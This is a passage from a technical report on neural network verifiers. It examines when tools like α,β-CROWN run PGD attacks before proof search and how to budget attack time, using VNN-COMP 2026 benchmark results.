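Influence here means the absolute value of an input's coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of that input's range. The switch at 20 seconds comes from another patience setting, which brings in slower but tighter bounds if the fast ones have not settled the instance by then.

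The large number of restarts helps find violations that PGD rarely reaches. If one run succeeds with probability 0.001, the default 64 restarts find a counterexample with probability 6%, while 10,000 restarts find one with probability 99.995%. At 100 steps each, 10,000 restarts take up to a million gradient steps. The networks have only about 13,000 parameters, so this is roughly 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second if it runs the restarts as a large batch.

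The timing of the main attack is less clear. The configuration also turns off the separate bounding pass that normally precedes an `after` attack, so the first bounds have to come from the splitting procedure. MathWorks doesn't specify whether the attack runs just before splitting starts or after the first round of bounds. If it runs before splitting, α,β-CROWN in effect attacks first on this benchmark too. The 80-second delay for attacks on subregions applies either way.

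MathWorks doesn't give the developers' reasons, but the ACAS Xu benchmark suggests some. In 2026, the best tools found counterexamples on only 47 of its 186 instances, so an early attack would be wasted on most of the others. The networks have only five inputs, so repeated splitting soon produces boxes small enough for the bounds to be tight. A round of CROWN bounds on 1,000 subregions also needs far less computation than a million gradient steps.

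There is still a good case for running a much smaller attack at the start, because violations of property 2 are often common enough for random sampling to find. A tool could test about 2,000 samples before computing any bounds and leave the 10,000 restarts for later.

The case for attacking first is stronger on large image classifiers, where computing bounds takes longer and splitting 3,072 input ranges is impractical. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested a way to speed up α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound on four sets of image instances, with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The initial PGD attack found counterexamples for all the violated instances that the tool solved, so faster branch-and-bound could help only on instances where the property holds.

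### Tools whose descriptions leave the order open

The 2026 competition entry for n2v, a Python successor to NNV, lists PGD among the tool's features but doesn't say at what stage it runs. The 2021 and 2022 entries for VeriNet, from Imperial College London, mention a gradient-based local search for counterexamples. VeriNet bounds the network with linear functions, passes the result to a linear-programming solver and splits when necessary, but the entries don't say at which of these steps the search begins.

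The 2026 entries for NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum mention no attack stage. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records conflicting combinations of ReLU states so the tool doesn't try them again. PyRAT and nnenum compute sets of possible outputs and split when these are too loose. Marabou's 2021 entry describes running two methods in parallel, but both could prove properties. Some processors solved the problem with Gurobi, and the rest ran a different complete procedure.

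All of these tools can find counterexamples through proof search. If a short competition entry doesn't mention an attack stage, that is weak evidence that the tool has none. The 2021, 2022 and 2026 entries for α,β-CROWN don't mention PGD either, although Li and colleagues place PGD at the start of the tool's usual pipeline.

### How the attack stage became common

Several leading verifiers used gradient attacks by 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* describes such attacks in four of its twelve entries: VeriNet (second place), ERAN and OVAL (tied for third), and DNNF, which only searched for counterexamples. In its incomplete mode, ERAN ran PGD first and then tried increasingly precise and computationally intensive bounds.

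The scoring rules that year gave developers little reason to add an attack. A correct "holds" answer always earned ten points, but a correct "violated" answer earned only one unless the organisers' random tests and simple attacks had failed to find a counterexample, in which case it also earned ten. Some benchmark designers also removed easy violations in advance. One image benchmark included only images for which PGD, run with 100 steps and five restarts, had found no counterexample. DNNF finished last of the twelve tools.

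From 2022, every correct "violated" answer earned ten points, and if two tools disagreed, the one that answered "violated" needed a valid counterexample. A fast attack could now earn as many points as a long proof, and it produced the required counterexample directly. The entries don't show an immediate change. Only three of that year's eleven tools, CGDTest, VERAPAK and VeriNet, described searches based on gradients or sampling.

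By 2026, six of thirteen entries placed an attack before proof search: ACT, Agate, NNV, n2v, SobolBox and SuperSimple. The counts for every year are minimums because they leave out α,β-CROWN. The change is clearest in NNV's entry, which described only reachability analysis in 2021 but by 2026 put a search by simulation first on every benchmark. SuperSimple's developer chose PGD as the first step of a teaching example, which suggests that the attack stage had become standard practice.

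The table lists the arrangements by tool, with the year of the description or configuration, since later versions may differ.

| Tool | Search method | Position | Stopping rule | Source year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, defaults | PGD | Before bounds | First counterexample, or 100 steps from each of 64 starts | 2026 |
| α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu | PGD | Set to `after`; on subregions from 80 seconds | First counterexample, or 10,000 starts | 2023 |
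| SuperSimple | PGD | Before bounds | Not stated | 2026 |
| NNV | Simulation | Before reachability analysis | Fixed number of samples | 2026 |
| ERAN, incomplete mode | PGD | Before bounds | Not stated | 2021 |
| Agate | Adversarial attack | Parallel with the proof | Not stated | 2026 |
| OVAL | MI-FGSM | During branch-and-bound | Not stated | 2021 |
| VERAPAK | Representative points | In each region, before verifying it | First round with a counterexample | 2022 |
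| MN-BaB | No separate attack described | Check inside branch-and-bound | Upper bound below zero | 2022 |
| VeriNet | Gradient-based local search | Not stated | Not stated | 2021, 2022 |
| n2v | PGD | Not stated | Not stated | 2026 |
| Marabou | None described | – | – | 2021, 2022 |
| NeuralSAT, nnenum, PyRAT | None described | – | – | 2026 |

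## Dividing the time between attack and proof

A tool that attacks before it tries to prove a property needs a rule for when to stop the attack. If the attack stops too soon, the proof stage has to find violations that a few more gradient steps would have found. If the attack runs too long, the tool wastes time on every instance where the property holds, and it may time out on a proof it could otherwise have finished.

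### When attacking first saves time

A simple model compares a verifier that attacks first with one that runs only the proof stage. It needs five quantities:

- π, the share of instances that are violated
- *s*, the attack's success rate on violated instances
- *a*, the time a successful attack takes
- *A*, the full attack budget, which the tool uses up whenever the attack fails
- *P*, the time the proof stage would take to find a counterexample on a violated instance

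The attack succeeds on a share π*s* of all instances. Each success replaces *P* seconds of proof search with *a* seconds of attack, which saves *P* − *a*. On the remaining share, 1 − π*s*, the tool spends *A* seconds on the attack and then runs the proof anyway. The average saving per instance is therefore

π*s*(*P* − *a*) − (1 − π*s*)*A*.

The time it takes to prove that a property holds does not appear in the formula, because the tool spends that time either way.

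Suppose that a quarter of the instances are violated and the attack finds 90% of those violations in 0.3 seconds each, while the proof stage would need 30 seconds. Successful attacks then save 0.225 × 29.7 = 6.68 seconds per instance on average. Failed attacks use their full time budget of *A* seconds, which adds an average of 0.775 × *A* seconds per instance. The two are equal when *A* is about 8.6 seconds, and with a longer budget the attack takes more time than it saves.

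The best budget is much shorter than this break-even point, because most successes come early. Suppose the success rate grows with the budget as *s* = 0.9(1 − e^(−*A*/0.3)), so that successful attacks take 0.3 seconds on average if nothing cuts them off. The savings are then:

| Attack budget | Violations found | Average saving per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 73% | 5.0 seconds |
| 1 second | 87% | 5.7 seconds |
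| 2 seconds | 90% | 5.1 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 90% | 2.8 seconds |
| 8.6 seconds | 90% | 0.0 seconds |

Setting the derivative of the saving to zero shows that another second of attack is worthwhile as long as its chance of finding a counterexample is above roughly 1/*P*, or 3.3% in this example. That chance is taken over all the instances still open, including those that hold. After the attack has found 90% of the violations, only 0.025/0.775, or 3.2%, of the open instances are violated. Even another attack that found all of these violations instantly would save only about one second per open instance.

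*P* is easy to overestimate because it should be averaged over the violations that the attack can find, which the proof stage may also find quickly. If the proof stage would find them in two seconds instead of 30, the break-even budget drops from 8.6 seconds to 0.5. If it would never find them, *P* is the time remaining before the limit.

The violated share also varies widely. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three GPU verifiers on image classifiers with the same perturbation limit, 0.012. For ReLU networks trained on MNIST, 128 of the 2,308 instances settled by at least one verifier were violated. For those trained on CIFAR-10, 2,262 of 2,364 were violated. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the break-even budget is 1.6 seconds for the MNIST networks and about three minutes for the CIFAR-10 networks. A budget that suits one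 set of networks may therefore be a hundred times too long or too short for another.

### What a time limit changes

The model so far assumes that every proof eventually finishes. Under a fixed limit *T*, an attack of *A* seconds leaves only *T* − *A* for the proof, so the tool times out on every proof that would otherwise have finished in the last *A* seconds.

Take five instances with a limit of 100 seconds. The table gives the time each stage would need if it ran alone.

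| Instance | Attack alone | Proof stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 12 seconds | Never |
| 3 | Never | 2 seconds |
| 4 | Never | 85 seconds |
| 5 | Never | Never |

These times determine the result of any budget:

| Attack budget | Instances settled | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 4 | 322 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1, 3, 4 | 297 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 223 seconds |
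| 20 seconds | 1, 2, 3 | 234 seconds |

An attack budget of 12 seconds is just enough to find the counterexample for instance 2. Raising it to 20 seconds leaves too little time to finish the proof for instance 4.

Such losses can occur in practice. On ACAS Xu in 2026, where the time limit was 116 seconds, n2v needed 110 seconds for one proof and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, needed 107 for another. Ten more seconds of attack would have pushed both past the limit. The risk was small for α,β-CROWN because it finished almost all its ACAS Xu proofs within 13 seconds.

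VNN-COMP 2026 gave no bonus for speed, so a correct answer after 115 seconds earned as many points as one after 0.3 seconds. A developer who wants points should therefore count the instances solved rather than the average time saved. A longer attack gains points when it finds counterexamples that the proof stage would have missed in the remaining time, and loses points when it leaves too little time to finish proofs.

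Suppose a benchmark has 200 instances and a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Extending the attack from five seconds to 15 finds three more counterexamples, one of which the proof stage would have found anyway, but leaves too little time to finish one proof. The net gain is one instance, or ten points. If 150 instances are still unsolved after the first five seconds, the extension can also add as much as 25 minutes of computation. That is worthwhile in the competition but probably not for a company that rents the GPU and wants to check thousands of networks.

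Without a speed bonus, the order of the stages also matters less. A tool that gives the attack 12 seconds and the proof 88 settles the same instances whichever runs first, unless one stage uses the other's results. A speed bonus would again favour starting with a short attack.

### When to give up

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of restarts, as α,β-CROWN does. With the same random seed, software and hardware, the attack usually gives the same result, which makes experiments easy to repeat. But the time it takes depends on the network. If a GPU can process 64 restarts together at 5 milliseconds per step, 100 steps take half a second. On a larger network, where the restarts must be split into eight batches and each step takes 200 milliseconds per batch, the same attack takes 160 seconds, longer than the time limit on many benchmarks.

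Limiting the attack to a fixed number of seconds makes its running time predictable. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) describes a verifier that allows its attack ten seconds by default, and the paper's experiments had a limit of 60 seconds per input. But a slower or busier computer completes fewer attack steps in the same time, so the verifier may find a counterexample in one run and miss it in the next.

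A tool can also reserve a share of the time limit for the attack, which prevents the attack from using up a short limit. In the 2026 competition, the limit was 20 seconds for safeNLP and up to 480 seconds for a benchmark on traffic signs, so a 5% share would allow one second and up to 24 seconds, respectively. However, the limit is a poor guide to how long an attack needs. If a user raises it from two minutes to an hour to give a difficult proof more time, the attack's share grows from six seconds to three minutes, even if the attack rarely succeeds after the first second.

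The remaining option is to stop when the attack no longer makes progress, for example when 20 restarts in a row have failed to lower the best margin by at least 1%. This adapts to each instance but can stop the attack too early or too late. In the unit-square example, half the starting points have a margin of exactly 1 and a gradient of zero, so a tool that stops after three restarts with equal margins would miss the violation one time in eight. On a property that holds by a small amount, the best margin may keep falling slowly towards a positive minimum, and each small improvement prolongs a search that cannot succeed.

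These rules work better together. A tool can run restarts in batches and stop when they no longer make progress. It can also cap the attack time, in seconds for large networks and as a share of the time limit when that limit is short. If its developers have timings from similar instances, they can set the caps where the chance of another success falls below 1/*P*.

### Instance times on ACAS Xu

The report by Ladner and colleagues lists the time each tool took on each ACAS Xu instance in 2026, excluding start-up time. The competition ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on a machine with a GPU, and SuperSimple and nnenum on one with 64 virtual CPUs.

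| Tool | Violated instances | Instances that hold |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.27–0.51 seconds | Usually 1.4–2.5 seconds |
| SuperSimple | 0.22–6.13 seconds | About 6.5 or 9.6 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | Mostly under 0.2 seconds | Usually 11–13 seconds |
| nnenum | Mostly about 0.1 seconds | 0.01–77.5 seconds |

α,β-CROWN settled all 47 violated instances in about half a second or less. The easiest proofs took it 0.26 to 0.28 seconds, and most of the others at least 1.4. A failed attack lasting about a second could explain the jump, since the tool's published ACAS Xu configuration allows 10,000 restarts, but so could the work of setting up the first round of splitting.

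These times suggest that a long attack would not have saved α,β-CROWN any time here. About 25% of the instances were violated. If the proof stage took two seconds to find each violation and the attack found every one in 0.3 seconds, the attack would save time overall only if its time limit were below about 0.6 seconds per instance.

Speed mattered little for the score, as NeuralSAT's results show. NeuralSAT found most counterexamples almost at once but took at least 11 seconds for every proof, even for properties that α,β-CROWN proved in less than 0.3 seconds. An 11-second attack before each proof would produce this pattern, but the tool's entry mentions no attack stage, so the delay may have another cause. The delay adds up to about 25 minutes over the 139 properties that hold, but NeuralSAT still proved all of them.

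SuperSimple gives the clearest view of an attack over time, because PGD produces all its "violated" answers. It found 38 counterexamples:

| Time into the run | New counterexamples | Attack time per new counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 second | 16 | 11 seconds |
| 1–2 seconds | 7 | 24 seconds |
| 2–3 seconds | 8 | 20 seconds |
| 3–5 seconds | 4 | 77 seconds |
| 5–6.5 seconds | 3 | 75 seconds |

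The last column counts the attack time on every instance still open, and the property holds on most of them. After the first three seconds, the attack therefore saves time only if the proof stage would need more than about 75 seconds to find each remaining violation. Other tools were far faster on the seven instances where SuperSimple's attack took more than three seconds. For example, nnenum, whose entry mentions no attack stage, needed 0.07 to 0.28 seconds.

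Those seven counterexamples were still worth 70 points to SuperSimple itself, which would have returned "unknown" without the attack. But the attack added several seconds to the runtime on every property that holds. One successful attack took 6.13 seconds, and the easier proofs took about 6.5 seconds each, including the attack, so the quick CROWN bound probably took less than half a second. If SuperSimple had computed that bound first, it could have skipped the attack on these easier instances.

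Longer attacks make more sense on difficult image classifiers. On the benchmark Kaulen built from the six image classifiers mentioned earlier, α,β-CROWN needed 181, 298 and 481 seconds for three of its proofs, while SuperSimple found one counterexample after 31 seconds. An attack that long would be wasteful on ACAS Xu, but it is a small fraction of the time a proof may take on these networks.

Start-up times can outweigh all these differences. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 7.5 for PyRAT and 0.9 for nnenum. The competition adjusts its time limits for this overhead, so a slow start doesn't lower a tool's score. But a user who launches α,β-CROWN separately for each of a thousand pictures spends more than an hour and a half starting it. Keeping the program loaded between instances would save far more time than shortening a 0.3-second attack.

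### Veriphi's fivefold speedup

Deshmukh and colleagues report one of the few direct comparisons of verification with and without an attack. The tool they tested, Veriphi, first runs FGSM, which takes a single signed gradient step, and I-FGSM, which repeats it. If neither finds an adversarial example, Veriphi computes bounds with software from the α,β-CROWN project. On 512 MNIST images with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the average time was 1.21 seconds for α-CROWN alone and 0.22 seconds when the attacks ran first. The attacks settled 40% of the images.

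Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the speedup to these early counterexamples, but skipping 40% of the proofs can explain only a small part of it. If the other 60% still took 1.21 seconds each, the average would be

0.08 + 0.6 × 1.21 ≈ 0.81 seconds,

where 0.08 seconds is the reported average for the attack phase. That is a speedup of 1.5, compared with the reported 5.5.

The rest must come from faster bounding. The formal phase took 0.14 seconds on average. This average must include the images that never reached the formal phase, since 0.08 and 0.14 add up to the reported total of 0.22. The images that did reach it therefore took about 0.23 seconds each (0.14/0.6), roughly a fifth of α-CROWN's time in the comparison run.

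One possible explanation, that the attacks removed the slowest images, is unlikely for α-CROWN. Those images would have needed about 2.7 seconds each in the comparison run, more than eleven times as long as the rest. Such a gap would be plausible for a method that splits hard problems many times, but α-CROWN does a similar amount of work on every image when it runs a set number of optimisation steps without splitting.

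Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the comparison run was unusually slow. In that experiment, α-CROWN took 0.22 seconds per image on a network trained to resist PGD, with a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 0.08. This is close to the 0.23 seconds in the combined method and far below the 1.21 seconds in the comparison run. The slow run may have included one-time set-up time or used different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

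If α-CROWN normally takes 0.22 seconds, attacking first saves little time, since the combination would average 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0.21 seconds. Attacking first mainly helps by giving more answers, because bounds alone cannot produce a counterexample. The attack changed 40% of the results from "unknown" to "violated".

### Automatic configuration and early termination

Developers could let a configurator choose the budget. A configurator is a program that tries many combinations of settings on a set of training instances and keeps the best, and these settings could include the number of restarts or the attack's time limit. Its choice would depend on what it optimises, since minimising total time favours shorter attacks than maximising the number of settled instances. It would also depend on the training set. A budget learned on König's CIFAR-10 networks, where almost all the settled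 instances were violated, would be far too long for the MNIST networks.

Tuning by hand is difficult. König notes that most verifiers have dozens of parameters, and tested every verifier with its default settings because practitioners would probably use those. Developers who enter competitions see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to each one. Competition results may therefore reflect attack budgets that an ordinary user would not set.

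Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos addressed this problem in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. Ladner and colleagues cite it on how complex modern verifiers are to configure. The title and this citation don't show whether the attack was among the settings tuned, so the paper can't serve as evidence about how best to divide the time.

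A related method saves time by abandoning runs that are likely to fail. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, pause the verifier at regular intervals and use a classifier to predict whether it will settle the instance before the time limit. If the classifier predicts with enough confidence that it won't, they stop the run and record "unknown". A confidence threshold of 0.5 ends doubtful runs early, while 0.99 stops only those that look almost certain to fail.

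The potential saving is large because unsettled instances take up much of the total time. In the runs without early termination, α,β-CROWN settled 918 of 929 instances on one benchmark in 1.5 GPU hours, and 767 of 947 on another in 41 hours.

The classifier uses inputs fixed at the start, such as the first proven bounds and the number of ReLUs that may need splitting. These also include the margin that the initial attack reached, so a failed attack can help predict whether the proof will finish. Other inputs track the proof's progress, including the number of branches and the share already proved.

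Using a classifier to decide whether to continue each run reduced total running time by 64% on average across α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL, with a similar number of instances settled. All three verifiers ran their usual attack at the start, and the classifier could only stop the whole run, not adjust the attack. A similar classifier could end an attack that is unlikely to succeed, or give a proof's remaining time to a longer attack when the proof is unlikely to finish, but Kaulen, König and Hoos tested neither.

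No controlled study of the split between attack and proof seems to exist. Such a study would run one verifier on the same instances and hardware and vary only the attack budget. The Veriphi comparison also changed the bounding time, and the competition compares tools that differ in almost every respect. The data would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could run the attack and the proof stage separately up to the full time limit and record when each finishes, as in the five-instance example. They could then calculate the result for every possible budget without further runs, although this would miss any benefit that one stage gets from the other's results.

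## How many violated instances attacks settle alone

How long an attack should run depends on how many violations it can find. Competition results give a rough idea, but they record only a tool's final answer. When a verifier that runs both an attack and a proof search returns "violated", the counterexample may have come from PGD in the first second or from branch-and-bound a minute later. The results identify violations found by the attack alone, through sampling or gradients, only for tools whose proof stage never produces a counterexample.

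SuperSimple meets this condition because all its "violated" answers come from PGD. In the 2026 competition, it ran on the same instances and under the same time limits as the leading verifiers, so its results indicate how many violated instances PGD can settle alone.

### Counts for each benchmark

The table uses the results Ladner and colleagues published for the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. "Known violated" is the highest number of counterexamples any one tool found. The last column covers SobolBox, which also finds counterexamples only by searching. A dash means the results list nothing for that tool.

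| Benchmark | Subject | Instances | Known violated | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| CORA | Image classification | 180 | 127 | 126 | – |
| SAT ReLU | Encoded logical formulas | 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench | Hidden counterexamples | 60 | 45 | 0 | – |
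| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 200 | 39 | 35 | – |
| Traffic signs | Binarised image classifiers | 45 | 36 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 200 | 33 | 33 | – |
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 150 | 29 | 29 | – |
| ReluSplitter | Altered networks from older benchmarks | 120 | 24 | 24 | – |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 17 | – | 17 |
| cGAN | Image generation | 21 | 12 | – | 10 |
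| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 12 | – | – |
| TLLVerifyBench | Synthetic two-input networks | 32 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Certified training | Image classification | 60 | 11 | 11 | – |
| Dist Shift | Sheared handwritten digits | 72 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| MetaRoom | Object recognition with camera movement | 100 | 6 | – | 4 |
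| ml4acopf | Power grids | 69 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2,889** | **1,183** | **1,007** | **355** |

The regular track had four more benchmarks, with 484 instances between them, but no tool received credit for a counterexample on any of them.

PGD found every known violation on eight benchmarks and all but one on CORA. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, PGD missed 81 known violations, 67 of them on SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU and ml4acopf. On the other eleven benchmarks, it found 973 of 987 (99%).

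SuperSimple finished ninth of thirteen tools overall, but only five found more counterexamples. Its simple attack found 1,007, which was 85% of the 1,182 found by the best verifier, α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, found 998. SuperSimple did much worse on proofs, where its simple bounds proved only 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

### Which denominator to use

The share of violations that PGD finds alone depends on which violations the calculation includes.

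| Violations included | SuperSimple's share |
|---|---|
| Known violations on benchmarks where it has results | 1,007 of 1,088 (93%) |
| The same, without safeNLP | 345 of 426 (81%) |
| All known violations in the regular track | 1,007 of 1,183 (85%) |
| The same, without safeNLP | 345 of 521 (66%) |
| Every instance that α,β-CROWN did not prove | 1,007 of 1,391 (72%) |

The first figure depends heavily on safeNLP, which accounts for 56% of all known violations in the track. Its 1,080 instances use only two small networks, each with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. PGD's perfect record there is good evidence about these two networks but little evidence about a deep image classifier. Another way to limit safeNLP's influence is to average the success rates of the individual benchmarks. Over the 14 benchmarks with known violations and SuperSimple results, this also gives 81%.

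The 85% figure adds six benchmarks, with 95 known violations, on which SuperSimple has no results, although its developer entered it on all six. Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, but they don't explain why SuperSimple did. The cause may have been a network operation that the program handled badly, or slow processing on a machine without a GPU. Two of the six benchmarks, Collins RUL and TLLVerifyBench, have 29 known violations that were evidently not hard to find, since SobolBox found all of them without using gradients. The 93% figure is therefore the better measure of PGD as a method, because the 85% figure also depends on how well SuperSimple ran.

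Both figures leave out violations that no tool found. On CIFAR-100, PGD found all 33 known violations, but α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 instances unsettled. If all 40 were violated, PGD would have found only 33 of 73, or 45%.

The same reasoning gives a range for the whole track. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties, so if its proofs are correct, at most 1,391 instances are violated, and at least 1,183 are already known to be. SuperSimple's share of all violations, known and unknown, is therefore between 72% and 85%. The lower end is unlikely because it assumes that every instance α,β-CROWN failed to prove is violated, including 77 vision-transformer instances that the benchmark's designers had already filtered with PGD.

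A smaller uncertainty in the other direction is that a few "known violations" may involve properties that hold, because the 2026 rules also credited counterexamples that narrowly missed the output condition.

### What SobolBox adds

SobolBox found 355 (43%) of the 827 known violations in the 11 benchmarks where it has results. Most of these violations are again in safeNLP, where SobolBox found 31%. On the other ten benchmarks, it found 152 of 165, or 92%.

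Sampling is already unreliable with 30 inputs. In the earlier linear example, 2.5% of random points are violations with five inputs, but only about four in ten million are with 30. SobolBox also refines its best samples, but the time limit on safeNLP was only 20 seconds. Many of its counterexamples on that benchmark took about half a second, which suggests they came from the first batch of samples.

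SobolBox did better than PGD on three benchmarks where both have results:

- On ACAS Xu, it found 42 violations and SuperSimple 38. The networks have only five inputs, so evenly spread points cover the region fairly well.
- On SAT ReLU, it found 49 and SuperSimple 34. Its mode for binary problems suits this benchmark exactly.
- On ml4acopf, it found three and SuperSimple none. The benchmark's designers had chosen the properties to resist PGD, which gives a different kind of search an advantage.

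SuperSimple's count on SAT ReLU may understate how close its search came, because it also had 14 incorrect results there. If these were all counterexamples that narrowly failed the check, PGD found or nearly found a valid counterexample for 48 of the 50 violated instances. They could also be false "holds" answers, and the totals fit either explanation.

Taking the better of the two tools on each benchmark gives 1,072 counterexamples, or 91% of the known violations. Without safeNLP, the figure is 410 of 521, or 79%. A verifier that ran both searches might find a few more, because the two tools can succeed on different instances of the same benchmark. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox settled at least one instance that SuperSimple missed, and both tools missed at least two, so together they found between 42 and 45 violations. On SAT ReLU, they found 49 or 50. The combined total is therefore between 1,072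 and 1,076.

The combination gains 65 counterexamples over SuperSimple alone. Of these, 43 are on benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results, so a working PGD implementation might have found many of them too. Another 15 are on SAT ReLU, where SobolBox has its special mode. Only the remaining seven, four on ACAS Xu and three on ml4acopf, are evidence that general-purpose sampling finds violations that PGD misses. In this competition, getting PGD to run on every network would probably have helped SuperSimple more than adding a second search method.

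### How benchmark design sets the figure

Many benchmark designers run an attack before deciding which instances to include. The choice of instances affects both the number of violations and the share that another attack can find.

The CIFAR-100 networks show how large this effect can be. Müller and colleagues give test results for one of them, a residual network with 17 convolutional layers, at a perturbation limit of 1/255. It classified 54.57% of the test images correctly. PGD, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, failed to break 40.42%, so it broke the remaining 14.15%. CROWN proved 29.08% robust. The share of violated instances in a benchmark then depends on which images the designers keep:

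| Images kept | Share that PGD breaks |
|---|---|
| All correctly classified images | 26% |
| Only those that CROWN cannot prove | 56% |
| Only those that PGD cannot break | 0% |

In 2022, the designers removed the images that PGD could break and those that CROWN could prove. The current version, from 2024, uses this network and a slightly larger one. The designers still removed the images that CROWN could prove, but they kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the benchmark, to help expose unsound verifiers. If they had kept every breakable image, such images would have made up well over half of the benchmark.

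This history also makes PGD's perfect score on CIFAR-100 less impressive. The designers could keep images as known violations only if they had already found counterexamples, and they probably found them with PGD. Another PGD attack would then probably succeed on the same images. TinyImageNet went through a similar selection, but tools found at least four violations there that SuperSimple missed.

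Removing the images that an attack can break has the opposite effect. Suppose a collection contains 100 violated instances, and its designers remove the 97 that their own attack breaks. If a competitor's attack then breaks one of the remaining three, its measured success rate is 33%, although the two attacks together break 98 of the original 100.

The 2021 image benchmark mentioned earlier, whose 72 images had all survived PGD, shows how thorough such a filter can be. The accuracies in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* suggest that PGD could have broken about 12 of 72 correctly classified images chosen at random. No tool reported a violation on the filtered set, and α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the properties, so the filter can have missed at most 14 violations.

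Other designers adjust the property instead of choosing among images. The ml4acopf benchmark tests whether a network's predictions for a power grid violate physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Its designers varied this tolerance and the size of the input perturbation until simple PGD no longer found counterexamples easily. SuperSimple's result of zero out of six is therefore what they intended, and it is weak evidence of how well PGD works on power-grid networks in general.

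The OVAL21 image benchmark, which the competition used in 2021 and 2022, sets a separate perturbation limit for each image. The designers searched for the largest limit at which a gradient attack with momentum still failed and the smallest at which a quick bounding method failed. They then set the limit two thirds of the way from the lower value to the higher. The bounding method usually fails at a smaller limit than the attack needs to succeed, so the chosen limit is usually too large for an easy proof and too small for an easy attack. The leading tools found only two violations among the benchmark's 30 instances.

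ReluSplitter makes proofs harder by rewriting a network so that more ReLUs need splitting. The new network computes the same function, so it has the same counterexamples. Its gradients are also the same almost everywhere, so an attack should find those counterexamples about as easily as before. Consistent with this, SuperSimple found all 24 violations but proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold. However, the 24 violations are not independent tests, because the benchmark contains several versions of the same original problems.

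Kaulen selected instances for the certified-training benchmark by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in earlier runs. For each of six networks, the benchmark includes two instances that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three that had timed out. An attack usually settles an instance early, so most instances that are easy to violate fall into the fastest group, which supplies only 12 of the 60 instances. PGD found all 11 known violations in the benchmark.

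Only 12 of the 32 TLLVerifyBench instances in 2026 were violated, although the benchmark's description implies that about three quarters should be. Each specification compares the network's single output with a random number, which is about equally likely to lie inside or outside the network's output range. If the number lies inside the range, the property is violated whichever way the inequality points. If it lies outside, the property is violated for only one direction of the inequality, and the designer chooses the direction at random. If each instance had a 75% chance of being violated, so few violations would occur less than once in 100,000 draws of 32 instances, so the description doesn't fully explain how the competition's instances arose.

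The two benchmarks that contribute most to SuperSimple's total had no such filter. safeNLP contains 1,080 randomly chosen instances. Its networks had been trained with PGD on the same kind of input regions, but 61% of the properties still failed. The CORA benchmark includes networks with and without robust training, and 71% of its properties failed. Across both benchmarks, SuperSimple found 788 of 789 known violations. Someone who verifies a newly trained network without filtering the instances is in a similar position, so these results may be a better guide to everyday use than results on filtered benchmarks.

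### Violated answers from tools with both stages

The competition totals don't support crediting every "violated" answer to adversarial attacks. PyRAT, whose competition entry describes no attack stage, found 1,093 counterexamples in the regular track, more than SuperSimple. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT found all 47, and NeuralSAT and nnenum, whose entries also describe no attack stage, found 44 each. Either these tools run attacks that their entries don't mention, or their proof methods find most of the violations that attacks would find.

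SuperSimple's results therefore show how many violations PGD can find alone, but not how many a verifier would miss without PGD, which could be far fewer. On safeNLP, PyRAT found 660 violations and SuperSimple 662. On the certified-training benchmark, SuperSimple found 11, PyRAT 10 and NeuralSAT 4, so the gain from an attack may depend more on the proof method there.

A tool's results on the same benchmark sometimes suggest which stage produced its counterexamples. The verifier n2v found 32 violations on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but proved no properties on either. SuperSimple found 33 and 35 and also proved none. Since n2v also includes PGD, its counterexamples on these benchmarks probably came from the attack.

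The same inference is riskier on SAT ReLU, where n2v and NNV each found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 properties that hold. Proof search can be good at one kind of answer and bad at the other, as Marabou was on this benchmark, so the counterexamples from n2v and NNV may have come from either the attack or the proof search.

In the lookahead-lemma study mentioned earlier, α,β-CROWN's initial PGD attack found every counterexample on four sets of image instances. This is the most direct evidence from inside a strong verifier. Competition organisers could provide similar evidence for all benchmarks by asking each team to report which stage of its tool produced each counterexample.

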